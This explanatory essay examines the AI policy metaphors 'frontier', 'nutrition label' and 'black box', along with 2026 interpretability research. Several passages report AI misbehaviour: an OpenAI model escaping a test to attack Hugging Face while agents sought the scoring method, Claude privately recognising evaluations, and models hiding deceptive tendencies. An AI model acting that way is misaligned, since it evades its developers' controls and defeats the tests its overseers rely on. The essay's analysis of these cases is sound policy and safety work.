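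The guide recommended "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given time. It noted that the word seemed to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, and mentioned John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a proposed Endless Frontier Act. The drawbacks it listed were that one person associated the word with American expansion and colonialism, and that speakers who used it might seem sympathetic to industry, which had settled on the term. The author's default was the plainer "advanced AI". The author thought "superintelligence" sounded too much like science fiction and "powerful AI" might excite people into racing to build it.

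Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar choice for a different reason, avoiding "general-purpose AI" because European legislators were already using it for a wider class of systems. Both documents support the sceptical view that speakers choose metaphors to suit a purpose. However, the guide appeared after the term had caught on, so it shows why some people kept using "frontier" but not why anyone first adopted it. Its advice also rested on untested impressions of how audiences react.

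### The case for watching a few developers

Defenders of the frontier category want heavy obligations to fall on very few companies. Most regulation of AI depends on how it is used, with one set of rules for policing and another for power stations. Those rules can miss a general-purpose model whose most dangerous user is an anonymous criminal, or one that behaves dangerously inside the company that built it. Regulators are more likely to catch such problems if they start with the developer.

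A narrow category also spares other developers from the rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a amount they estimated would cost about $100 million or more. A university department or small company was unlikely to reach that threshold by accident. Developers plan their computing budgets carefully, so they would know before training began whether the rules applied.

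Toner and Fist, two think-tank researchers who ran workshops on the subject in the summer of 2023, agreed that training compute is fairly easy to measure and verify, but expected companies to find ways around a fixed threshold. They compared this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers split up large sums to avoid being reported. They thought it too early to require licences or particular safety tests, because regulators lacked expertise and nobody had agreed which tests to use. They proposed starting with a register in which developers would report the computing power, test results and safety practices for their most advanced models.

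The case for the category depends on advanced models remaining expensive to build. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that if millions of people could make one, governments might have to concentrate on how people use the models and on defending against attacks. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, disputes the idea that there is only one frontier. In the talk *Bigger, Better, and Shinier* (2026), Jernite suggested that the term favours centralisation and implies that bigger is better. Jernite listed other frontiers, such as efficiency, speed and small size, and cited an Alibaba model whose base version cost less than $1.5 million to train. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument, but the argument identifies a real weakness, since a rule that covers only the largest models will miss any small ones that acquire a dangerous ability.

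The category can also miss the systems people build around a model. Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026) pointed out that agent systems such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are not models, and that the model inside one may not be a frontier model. Rules for models don't automatically cover these systems, although an agent's access to files and accounts partly determines how much damage it can do.

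### Conquest and lawlessness

Some critics object to the word "frontier" because of its history. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the PoliticsHome opinion article *AI has a racism and sexism problem* linked "frontier" metaphors to colonial expansion and argued that the threats from AI were already present. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI.'"

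Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier developed the objection in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security. They argued that frontiers have given Americans a "permission structure" for exploitation. In the California gold rush, miners trespassed on public land and still gained private claims to the minerals and use of the water. Sanders and Schneier saw the same pattern in AI companies that train models on copyrighted work without permission, and in OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour reviewing violent and sexual material. They wrote that growth on a frontier seems to have no cost because somebody else bears it. Their proposed remedies included decent employment terms for data workers, a publicly run alternative to corporate AI, and redistribution of the profits.

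Some listeners do associate "frontier" with colonialism, as the guide for policy staff acknowledged, but it is harder to show that the metaphor has led anyone to break a rule. Sanders and Schneier also cited Uber and Airbnb, which exploited or ignored local taxi and hotel laws, but those companies stood to make money from doing so whatever anyone called the internet. Copyright disputes and low pay can also be explained without the metaphor. And the 2023 paper that did most to establish "frontier AI" in policy used the term to argue for more regulation, including licences and government inspection.

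The older meaning still attracts people who want fewer rules. The geographer Stephanie Wakefield also sees a frontier as a place for rule-breaking, but approves of it. In *Frontier Panic*, Wakefield (2026) complained that since 2023 AI companies and governments had turned an open edge into a fenced-off danger zone. She compared their safety thresholds to the "planetary boundaries" of climate science, and argued that new forms of art and technology come from people experimenting freely. In her retelling of Turner, governments in the East tried to restrain western settlement and failed. But she also noted that the state had supplied the settlers with railways, land grants and army campaigns, so her own history doesn't support the idea of a frontier without government.

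Wakefield likened accounts of AI models going rogue to predicted climate disasters that had not occurred. Her essay opens, however, with an unreleased OpenAI model breaking out of a test and attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*). A rule against such attacks would not have targeted a free experimenter in a garage. Inspection before release would have come too late to prevent this one, so the incident supports the 2023 paper's argument for oversight during development.

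### Who set the agenda

Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible AI and took part in the Bletchley summit, made a different complaint when the government published its agenda in October 2023. He wrote that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI", and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Another researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, asked for the source of the OpenAI claim. This exchange prompted Nerlich's search, which showed that the phrase was at least five years old.

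Stilgoe had better grounds for suspecting industry influence on the new definition. Of the July 2023 paper's 24 listed authors, four gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one the research arm of Cohere, another AI company. OpenAI put up its own page about the paper, *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), the same day. Most of the other authors came from universities, think tanks and research organisations, and the paper stated that being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. It also warned that rules might favour industry because private companies held much of the necessary expertise. Toner and Fist raised the same danger, and they too had ties to the companies. Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft gave technical help at the workshops.

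The evidence supports the criticism that companies helped decide which risks the rules would cover, but not the broader claim that they invented a danger to suit themselves. A business might like a category that makes its product sound uniquely powerful or burdens its competitors, but licensing and compulsory outside testing would also have cost the leading companies money and restricted their freedom.

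The charge that the risks were imaginary was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now. That year, Anderljung and colleagues conceded that existing models did not appear to have the severe capabilities they had in mind, but argued for preparing anyway because those capabilities might arrive without warning. *Anticipatory AI ethics* later defended this kind of foresight, provided it stayed within futures that people can reasonably understand from what they already know about AI and society. The attack on Hugging Face has since given regulators a real case of agents evading their developer's controls.

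Stilgoe's concern about attention is still valid. On the eve of the summit, he and others planned to discuss policing, workers' rights, education and the climate at a fringe event. Toner and Fist accepted that discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs don't come mainly from the most advanced systems, and that policymakers who dealt only with frontier AI would neglect them. Anderljung and colleagues also called for urgent action on current risks alongside their own proposals. But a government has limited time and staff, and a summit devoted to frontier AI left less of both for other subjects.

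### A category that moves

A frontier moves as people advance, and so does the category. The guide for policy staff used GPT-4 as its example. That model was at the frontier in 2023, but it would presumably drop out of the category once OpenAI released a much more powerful GPT-5, even though GPT-4 itself would not have changed. According to Wakefield, the Frontier Model Forum has defined a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model can therefore lose that status a year after a rival has caught up with it.

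Removing a model from the "frontier" category because a better one exists makes little sense when the danger is known. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, it doesn't become safer when another company releases a better one. It may become more dangerous as copies spread and running it gets cheaper. Anderljung and colleagues gave a better reason for removing a model from the category, which is that society has improved its defences against what the model can do.

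Toner and Fist pointed out that the word "frontier" obscures a choice between two meanings. It can refer to the current cutting edge, which moves, or to any model above a fixed level of risk. The second meaning keeps a dangerous model under supervision, but it departs from ordinary usage because it eventually includes models far behind the best. It also requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding whether the rules apply. For that reason, some contributors to the 2023 paper preferred a definition based on novel and broad capabilities.

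Laws that set a fixed training-compute threshold face the same problem. Sexton cited estimates that at least 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by June 2025 and that 239 would pass 10<sup>26</sup> by 2030. A threshold that once covered only the few leading models would then cover hundreds, many of them far from any frontier.

Toner and Fist favoured the moving definition because they wanted governments to find out what the newest models could do. Those models are a good place to start looking for alignment risk, since a new ability to deceive evaluators may well appear first in the most capable systems. But companies also run older models as agents, with access to real accounts and files. A regulator that finds a dangerous tendency in one of those models needs authority over it for as long as people use it, even after it no longer counts as frontier.

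## The view that AI needs a "nutrition label"

People who want a "nutrition label" for AI focus on the buyer, whereas rules for frontier models focus on the developer. A hospital, school or parent choosing an AI product usually can't see what went into it or how often it fails. A short standard summary would let them compare products. The idea appeals to legislators partly because it requires companies to disclose information without making them ask for permission, and because almost everyone at a hearing has read a food label.

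### How food labels work

Food labels depend on agreed measurements. Manufacturers report the same few quantities, such as calories, fat and salt, in the same units for a stated amount of food. A calorie is the same amount of energy in soup as in biscuits, and a laboratory can check the figure. A shopper can therefore compare two packets without knowing anything about the factories that made them.

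Labels can also benefit people who never read them. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, a modelling study for England, describes how labels affect diets both by changing what shoppers choose and by leading manufacturers to change their recipes. A company that has to print an unflattering number has a reason to reduce it, and everyone who buys the product then eats the new recipe.

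*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of real labelling schemes and experiments in 11 countries, and reported the effects on consumers and manufacturers separately. In the table, the confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Group | Measure | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
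|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Consumers | Total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers | Other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Consumers | Vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Manufacturers | Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Manufacturers | Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

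The fall in trans fat is by far the largest effect, but it is based on only three results. Trans fat also faced bans and bad publicity during those years, so labels may not explain the whole fall. Labelling had no significant effect on how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate, or on the calories and fibre in products. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, noted in Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) that sodium and trans fat are both additives, which manufacturers may find easier to change than what occurs naturally in food. Many of the studies were not randomised, and the restaurant studies often covered a single meal.

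A stricter review found a smaller effect on consumers. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* (2025) combined 16 randomised studies and concluded that someone choosing a 600-calorie meal would pick one with 11 fewer calories, a reduction of 1.8%, if the menu or packet showed the calorie count. Cochrane had high confidence in this result but did not look at what manufacturers did.

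Simple verdicts may influence shoppers more than figures do. According to *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, warnings about particular nutrients made the odds of choosing a healthier product about 3.6 times as high, versus 1.5 times for traffic-light colours. But Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label. A warning also requires someone to decide how much sugar is too much, and AI regulators have rarely agreed on an equivalent threshold.

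### From food to privacy, data and models

Privacy researchers borrowed the food label before AI researchers did. In 2009 Patrick Kelley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a "nutrition label" for privacy, a grid meant to replace the long privacy policies that few website visitors read. Apple adopted the idea for its App Store in December 2020. Developers must now declare which kinds of data an app collects and whether they link the data to the user.

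The Dataset Nutrition Label followed in 2018. Sarah Holland and four colleagues designed it for data used to train AI systems, and tested it on records of payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors. The label described where the data came from, what each column meant, and how the columns related to one another. Unlike a food label, which is written for shoppers, it was meant for specialists deciding whether to train a model on the data.

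Other documents that people now call nutrition labels drew on a different field. Also in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, an idea they took from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet giving its operating limits and test results. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others then proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses, test results and limits. They wanted developers to report results separately for groups such as men and women or young and old, because a good average can hide frequent errors for some people.

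Calling a model card a nutrition label makes it sound more standardised than it is. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer chooses which tests to report and how to describe the model's failures, so two cards may not report any of the same measures.

### The exchange of May 16, 2023

Richard Blumenthal, the chairman of a prominent Senate hearing on AI, proposed "scorecards and nutrition labels" in an opening statement, before any witness had spoken, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He wanted to make companies compete on safety and trustworthiness.

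Blumenthal then asked Sam Altman of OpenAI whether independent testing laboratories should provide such labels. The labels would indicate whether people could trust the content, "what the ingredients are", and what garbage might have gone in. Blumenthal cited as a precedent the government's test of facial recognition software, which produces a scorecard of each system's abilities and flaws.

Altman replied, "Yes. I think that's a great idea." He said companies should publish their own test results, including a model's strengths and weaknesses, before releasing it, and that independent audits were also very important. He thought users were fairly good at spotting mistakes but worried that they would check less as the models improved.

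Blumenthal moved on to jobs, but the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked to return to the first question. Marcus said "we absolutely need to do that", but he said the hardest scientific problem with these models is finding out how they generalise, meaning which answers they have memorised and which they can work out. The more of a test's material the training set contains, the less useful the test is for measuring accuracy.

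Suppose a company reports that its model answers 90% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. If the exam and its answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and the score would be a poor guide to how it handles a new patient. If they weren't, the same score would be impressive. An outside tester who can't inspect the data can't tell which is true. A laboratory can measure the salt in a soup without seeing the recipe, but a tester needs to know what a language model was trained on to interpret the figures on its label.

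Blumenthal had asked about ingredients, but Altman's answer covered test results and inaccuracies, not training data. Later in the hearing Marcus complained that people outside OpenAI did not know what data GPT-4 was trained on: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." IBM's Christina Montgomery, the third witness, mentioned technology for producing a fact sheet with the "ingredients" of the training data, as well as data sheets and model cards. Everyone who took up the idea favoured some kind of label, but the food metaphor made it hard to tell how much disclosure each of them wanted.

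That September the Senate subcommittee responsible for consumer protection held its own hearing on AI transparency. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the subcommittee's chairman, John Hickenlooper, wanted to help Americans understand what AI can and cannot do. The senior Republican, Marsha Blackburn, thought many discussions had focused on "doomsday scenarios" and introduced this one as a discussion of consumer harm, trust and transparency. A label fits that agenda because consumer-protection officials already know how to enforce one.

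### Two bills in Congress

The AI Labeling Act would require companies to attach a visible notice to AI-generated material, along with a machine-readable record of the system used and the time of creation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). Senator Brian Schatz introduced the current version with John Curtis and Mark Warner on June 24, 2026. Actors' and songwriters' organisations support the bill. In a statement published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), the head of an association of voice actors said audiences deserve to know what is real.

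The label proposed in the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) is more like the word "artificial" on a packet of sweets than a nutrition panel. It could help someone recognise a cloned voice, but it wouldn't disclose how the system was trained or how it behaves when it has access to files. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) is much closer to what Blumenthal and Marcus discussed. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, a year to write disclosure rules. Companies would describe where their training data came from, its size and composition, the model's purposes and foreseeable risks, its test performance, and the computing power used. They would publish this in a "human-readable and consumer-friendly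 format", and the FTC would host a machine-readable version on its own site. The bill does not use the words "nutrition" or "label", but it would let a company comply by putting the required information in a model card.

The rules would apply to a company whose model has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or whose training compute exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They could also apply to a company whose model performs strongly at tasks that pose a significant risk. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Companies could black out details to protect security but would have to justify each redaction, and the FTC could penalise violations.

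Alignment risk is a minor part of the bill. The bill lists a dozen subjects on which companies must describe how their models handle risky requests, from medical advice and biological weapons to elections and hiring, but the list does not include deceiving overseers or resisting correction. A company would also describe its efforts to align the model with a government risk framework, a similar approved standard, or its own specification of how the model should behave. Publishing a specification would help outsiders judge whether a model had departed from it, but the bill's wording seems to let a company choose one of the other standards instead.

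Don Beyer introduced the bill on March 26, 2026, with Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, and LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action by the end of August. Beyer told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, that the sponsors had talked many times with the model developers and tried to "minimize objections". Those talks probably shaped the bill's details more than the food label metaphor did.

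### The label on clinical software

The US health department went further than Congress and put a disclosure requirement into force. It applied to predictive tools in certified electronic health record software, such as an alert that warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to the software's users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describe the contents, which for a sepsis alert would include:

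- who developed it, who paid for it, and when they released or revised it
- what it predicts, for which patients, and which uses are out of scope
- what data the developer used for training and testing
- whether it uses details such as a patient's demographic group or social circumstances
- how well it performs, and how the developer validated it
- its known risks and limits, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it

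A doctor could use this information. If the developer had trained the alert only on adults, the doctor would have a reason not to rely on it when it didn't go off for a sick child. But unlike a calorie count, which shoppers can see without asking, the information did not have to be on the screen beside the alert. HIMSS noted that developers could put it behind a link. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), the department's health technology office, known as ONC, encouraged clinicians to tell hospital leaders and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

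In December 2025 ONC proposed dropping the requirement entirely. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, called the disclosures AI "model card" requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reported in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that ONC wanted to drop them because nobody had shown that they were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

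The first reason deserves some weight, since a list that doctors don't open costs money and helps nobody. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it, so there had been little time to measure its effects. The White House's position would have been a reason to remove it regardless of the evidence.

ONC issued the final rule on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 that ONC had planned to remove, as Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also removes the AI disclosure requirements. According to Nonalgorithmic, it ends developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools as well. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*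 gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on January 1. The only mandatory label among the three measures will therefore soon end, while the two bills remain proposals.

### The case for labels

Labels can cover many systems that frontier rules leave out, such as a sepsis alert, which can harm a patient if it performs badly on similar people. Legislators can pass a disclosure rule without deciding which danger is worst or creating a licensing agency. The rule also gives journalists, researchers and courts a written statement to compare with what the system does.

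Large buyers may make better use of a label than shoppers do. A hospital network has technical staff, signs expensive contracts and can refuse to buy a product that has no results for patients like its own. But even expert buyers may now have little information to judge a product by. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) that information about foundation models' training data and testing is generally not available to the public.

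The food evidence also suggests that disclosure could influence developers even if few customers read it. A company that had to publish how often its agents ignored instructions would have a reason to lower that number, as food companies cut trans fat. This is the most promising argument for using labels to reduce alignment risk, because it relies on developers wanting to avoid embarrassment, so buyers wouldn't need the expertise to interpret the label.

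### Where the food comparison fails

A label is useful only if it is accurate, and the record of app privacy labels is discouraging. Apple relies on developers to describe their own apps. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), a study of 1,759 iPhone apps by Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, found that about a fifth of the updated versions declared that they collected no data. Around 80% of those contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code that can pass information about users to another company. More than two-thirds contacted a known tracking domain when first opened.

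Some of those developers may have lied, but others may not have known what the borrowed code did. AI companies face a similar problem when they build products on another company's model. The transparency bill would partly address this by requiring a link to the original developer's disclosures. It would also let the FTC penalise false statements. But it would accept a company's own test results, whereas Blumenthal had asked about independent laboratories.

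A label is also harder to keep accurate when the product changes. A manufacturer can print one label for a million identical tins of soup, but a developer may retrain a model after release, and a customer may connect it to a company's email and payment systems. An error that was harmless in a chat window could then send money to the wrong person. The House bill would require updated disclosures after a significant change to a model built on another model, but a list of training data can't describe every set of tools customers add later.

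AI has no equivalent of the calorie. Developers can report the share of questions a model answers correctly, but scores on different tests aren't comparable, and there is no accepted unit for honesty or willingness to be corrected. Regulators could require all developers to run the same test, which would allow a fair comparison at first. But once the test became public, its questions could end up in the training data, which is the problem Marcus described, and a model could more easily recognise the test. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them often would reduce both problems, but would make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's.

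Even a damning figure on the label might not lead to a better product. Food companies were able to remove trans fat because they knew where it was and had other fats to use. An AI company can leave a collection of pirated books out of its training data. But a developer may not know how to remove a tendency to deceive, which nobody added as an ingredient. Training the model until it passes the test reported on the label might fix the tendency or might only teach the model to hide it.

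Labelling also relies on the person at risk being able to choose. The sepsis patient did not choose the hospital's software, and a job applicant can't ask an employer to use a different screening program. Both depend on a buyer who may care more about the price. This is less of a problem with food labels, because the person who reads the label often eats the food.

When a company uses a model internally, it may have no customers to inform. The transparency bill applies to companies that offer use of a model or services based on it, and calls for disclosure before commercial deployment. Such disclosure could come too late to prevent harm during development, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

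## The view that AI is a "black box"

In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs can be observed but whose inner workings can't. Applied to AI, the phrase usually means that nobody can say how a system gets from a loan application to a refusal, or from a question to an answer. "Nobody" might mean the applicant, everyone outside the company, or the company's own engineers as well. The difference matters because a label can report only what the company knows, so a rule requiring one might help the applicant but may do nothing for engineers who don't understand the system themselves.

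### A sealed box with terminals

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, described the black box problem in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. An engineer receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output, applies whatever voltages or shocks seem useful, watches what comes out, and tries to work out what is inside. Ashby wrote that this had literally happened when a secret bombsight developed a fault and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Telephone engineers faced a milder version when they tested working machinery they didn't want to take apart.

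"Black box" described what an observer knew about a device. The bombsight could have been opened, and its designer might have understood it perfectly. Different mechanisms can also produce the same outputs, so tests show how a box has behaved but not necessarily what it contains. This limit matters for AI. For example, a calculator that always adds correctly and one that will start making errors next January would pass the same tests today.

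### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or government may keep a system's workings secret. Observers may lack the technical training to understand them. Or machine learning itself may be opaque at the scale that makes it useful, so that even experts with full access can't follow how the system reaches a result.

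Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. If it scores applicants with a confidential table of points, an inspector with legal powers can demand the table. If it publishes the table as program code, most applicants will still need somebody to explain it in plain language. But if it uses a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, an inspector can read every number, with help from the bank's engineers, and still not find the reason for the refusal. Nobody can explain the decision in plain language, because nobody knows the reason. The remaining options are to study what the numbers do, test the whole system from outside, or use a simpler model.

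Language models are usually opaque in all three ways. Developers often keep the training data secret, few legislators can read the code, and the developers themselves can't fully explain the results. Anthropic introduced its own research by admitting that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Engineers do know every arithmetic step the program carries out, so some academics reject such talk as mystification, but knowing each step doesn't explain what the steps achieve together.

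### Explanation duties in law

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale made the metaphor familiar to lawyers in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit, internet search and finance. He noted that "black box" also means the recorder in an aircraft, and thought both senses fitted companies that collect data on everyone and reveal little about themselves. He described companies that lock information away, use the law to keep it confidential, or bury it in needless complexity. Secrecy was a large part of the problem in 2015, and Pasquale proposed to remedy it with "qualified transparency", which would let regulators or auditors inspect a system without exposing it to competitors.

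European lawyers then argued over whether people have a right to an explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018, would create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. Explaining a particular decision is mentioned only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, which Wachter and her co-authors took to mean a general description of the system.

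The EU's highest court settled part of this argument in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. The judgment deals with secrecy and the customer's lack of expertise, but it is less helpful when the company doesn't understand its own model.

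In May 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on lenders' use of complex models, which it announced as protection from "black-box credit models". Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough. The bureau wrote that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. A lender that can't find the reasons therefore can't lawfully use the model for that decision. The bureau also warned lenders about software that explains a decision afterwards, because such software only approximates the model and lenders must be able to check the approximation.

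Regulators can apply this approach without waiting for scientific progress, because the lender that chose the model bears the consequences of its opacity. It works well for credit, where lenders can go back to simpler models. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot or a programming agent, since no simple model does the same work.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets several transparency duties for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, which addresses secrecy. They must also supply instructions and make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. People affected by certain decisions can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. The duties to instruct and explain mainly address lack of expertise, and they don't require an account of the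 model's inner workings. A nurse, for example, can interpret a sepsis alert by knowing how often such alerts are right, without knowing how the model produced it. General-purpose models come under separate rules.

### The claim that the problem was solved

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee examining language models that, although advocates of safety guidelines often mention the black box, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It concluded that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The committee had asked for evidence on safeguards, standards and regulation between July and September, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The firm also made the claim in a letter to President Biden, signed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack, among others.

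The firm didn't specify the advancements. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". The quotation appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of a book that argues for halting development of superintelligent AI, but Nanda's point doesn't depend on the book's conclusion. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded the claim was wrong.

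Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and was defending open-source AI, in which developers let anyone download and modify a model. A developer can't recall a model once other people have copied it, which is a reason to require tests before publication. That reason would be weaker if outsiders could read the published model and spot any danger. The disputed sentence therefore weakened one of the main arguments for regulating models that the firm wanted to keep unregulated.

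Andreessen Horowitz also confused secrecy with complexity in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*. Publishing a model makes its numbers public but doesn't explain what they mean. The firm made a better argument elsewhere in the submission, that open-source models let academics work without the restrictions of proprietary platforms. This is true, and some of the best attempts to understand language models use models that anyone can download. That argument supports letting researchers look inside models, but it doesn't support the firm's claim to legislators that researchers had already found the answer.

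### What researchers can read in 2026

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In an essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls that for decades most people assumed this was impossible, and he credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Neel Nanda still described his job as making sense of "mysterious black boxes".

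Researchers first studied neurons, the small units inside a network that respond more or less strongly to each input. They soon found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ideas. To separate the ideas, researchers trained a second network to approximate the first in a more readable form, but this proved hard to turn into a full explanation of the original network. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which it could measure progress.

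Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal activity directly into text. The method uses three copies of a model. Researchers record lists of numbers from inside the first copy as it reads or writes. The second turns each list into a written explanation, and the third tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies for accurate reconstructions, on the theory that a good explanation should preserve the information in the numbers.

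The method detected suspicions that the model had not expressed. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude knew it was being tested. Claude never mentioned this in its reasoning. The figure was 26% on a common set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share them. The last figure makes it unlikely that the method reports suspicion everywhere. It could still be responding partly to the artificial look of the tests, since the model's internal activity also carries information about the text.

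Anthropic warned that the tool's explanations can be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Researchers can catch such an error by rereading the text, but an invented account of the model's reasoning is harder to catch. The tool also writes hundreds of words or word-pieces for each list of numbers, so running it on everything a model does would take too much computation.

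Some researchers now think neurons were readable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata withdrew an interpretation he had helped establish. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. In a language model, Cammarata followed a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

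A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and suggested that about 90% of these sides had one main job and 7% had two related ones. He called this a working hypothesis and noted that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

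Two studies in November supported parts of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, found that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated ideas at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron responded to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, however, so reading one neuron rarely explains an answer.

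The critics in *Media Monitor* were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's needn't conflict, since a mechanic might be able to name 90% of an engine's parts and still have little idea how they work together.

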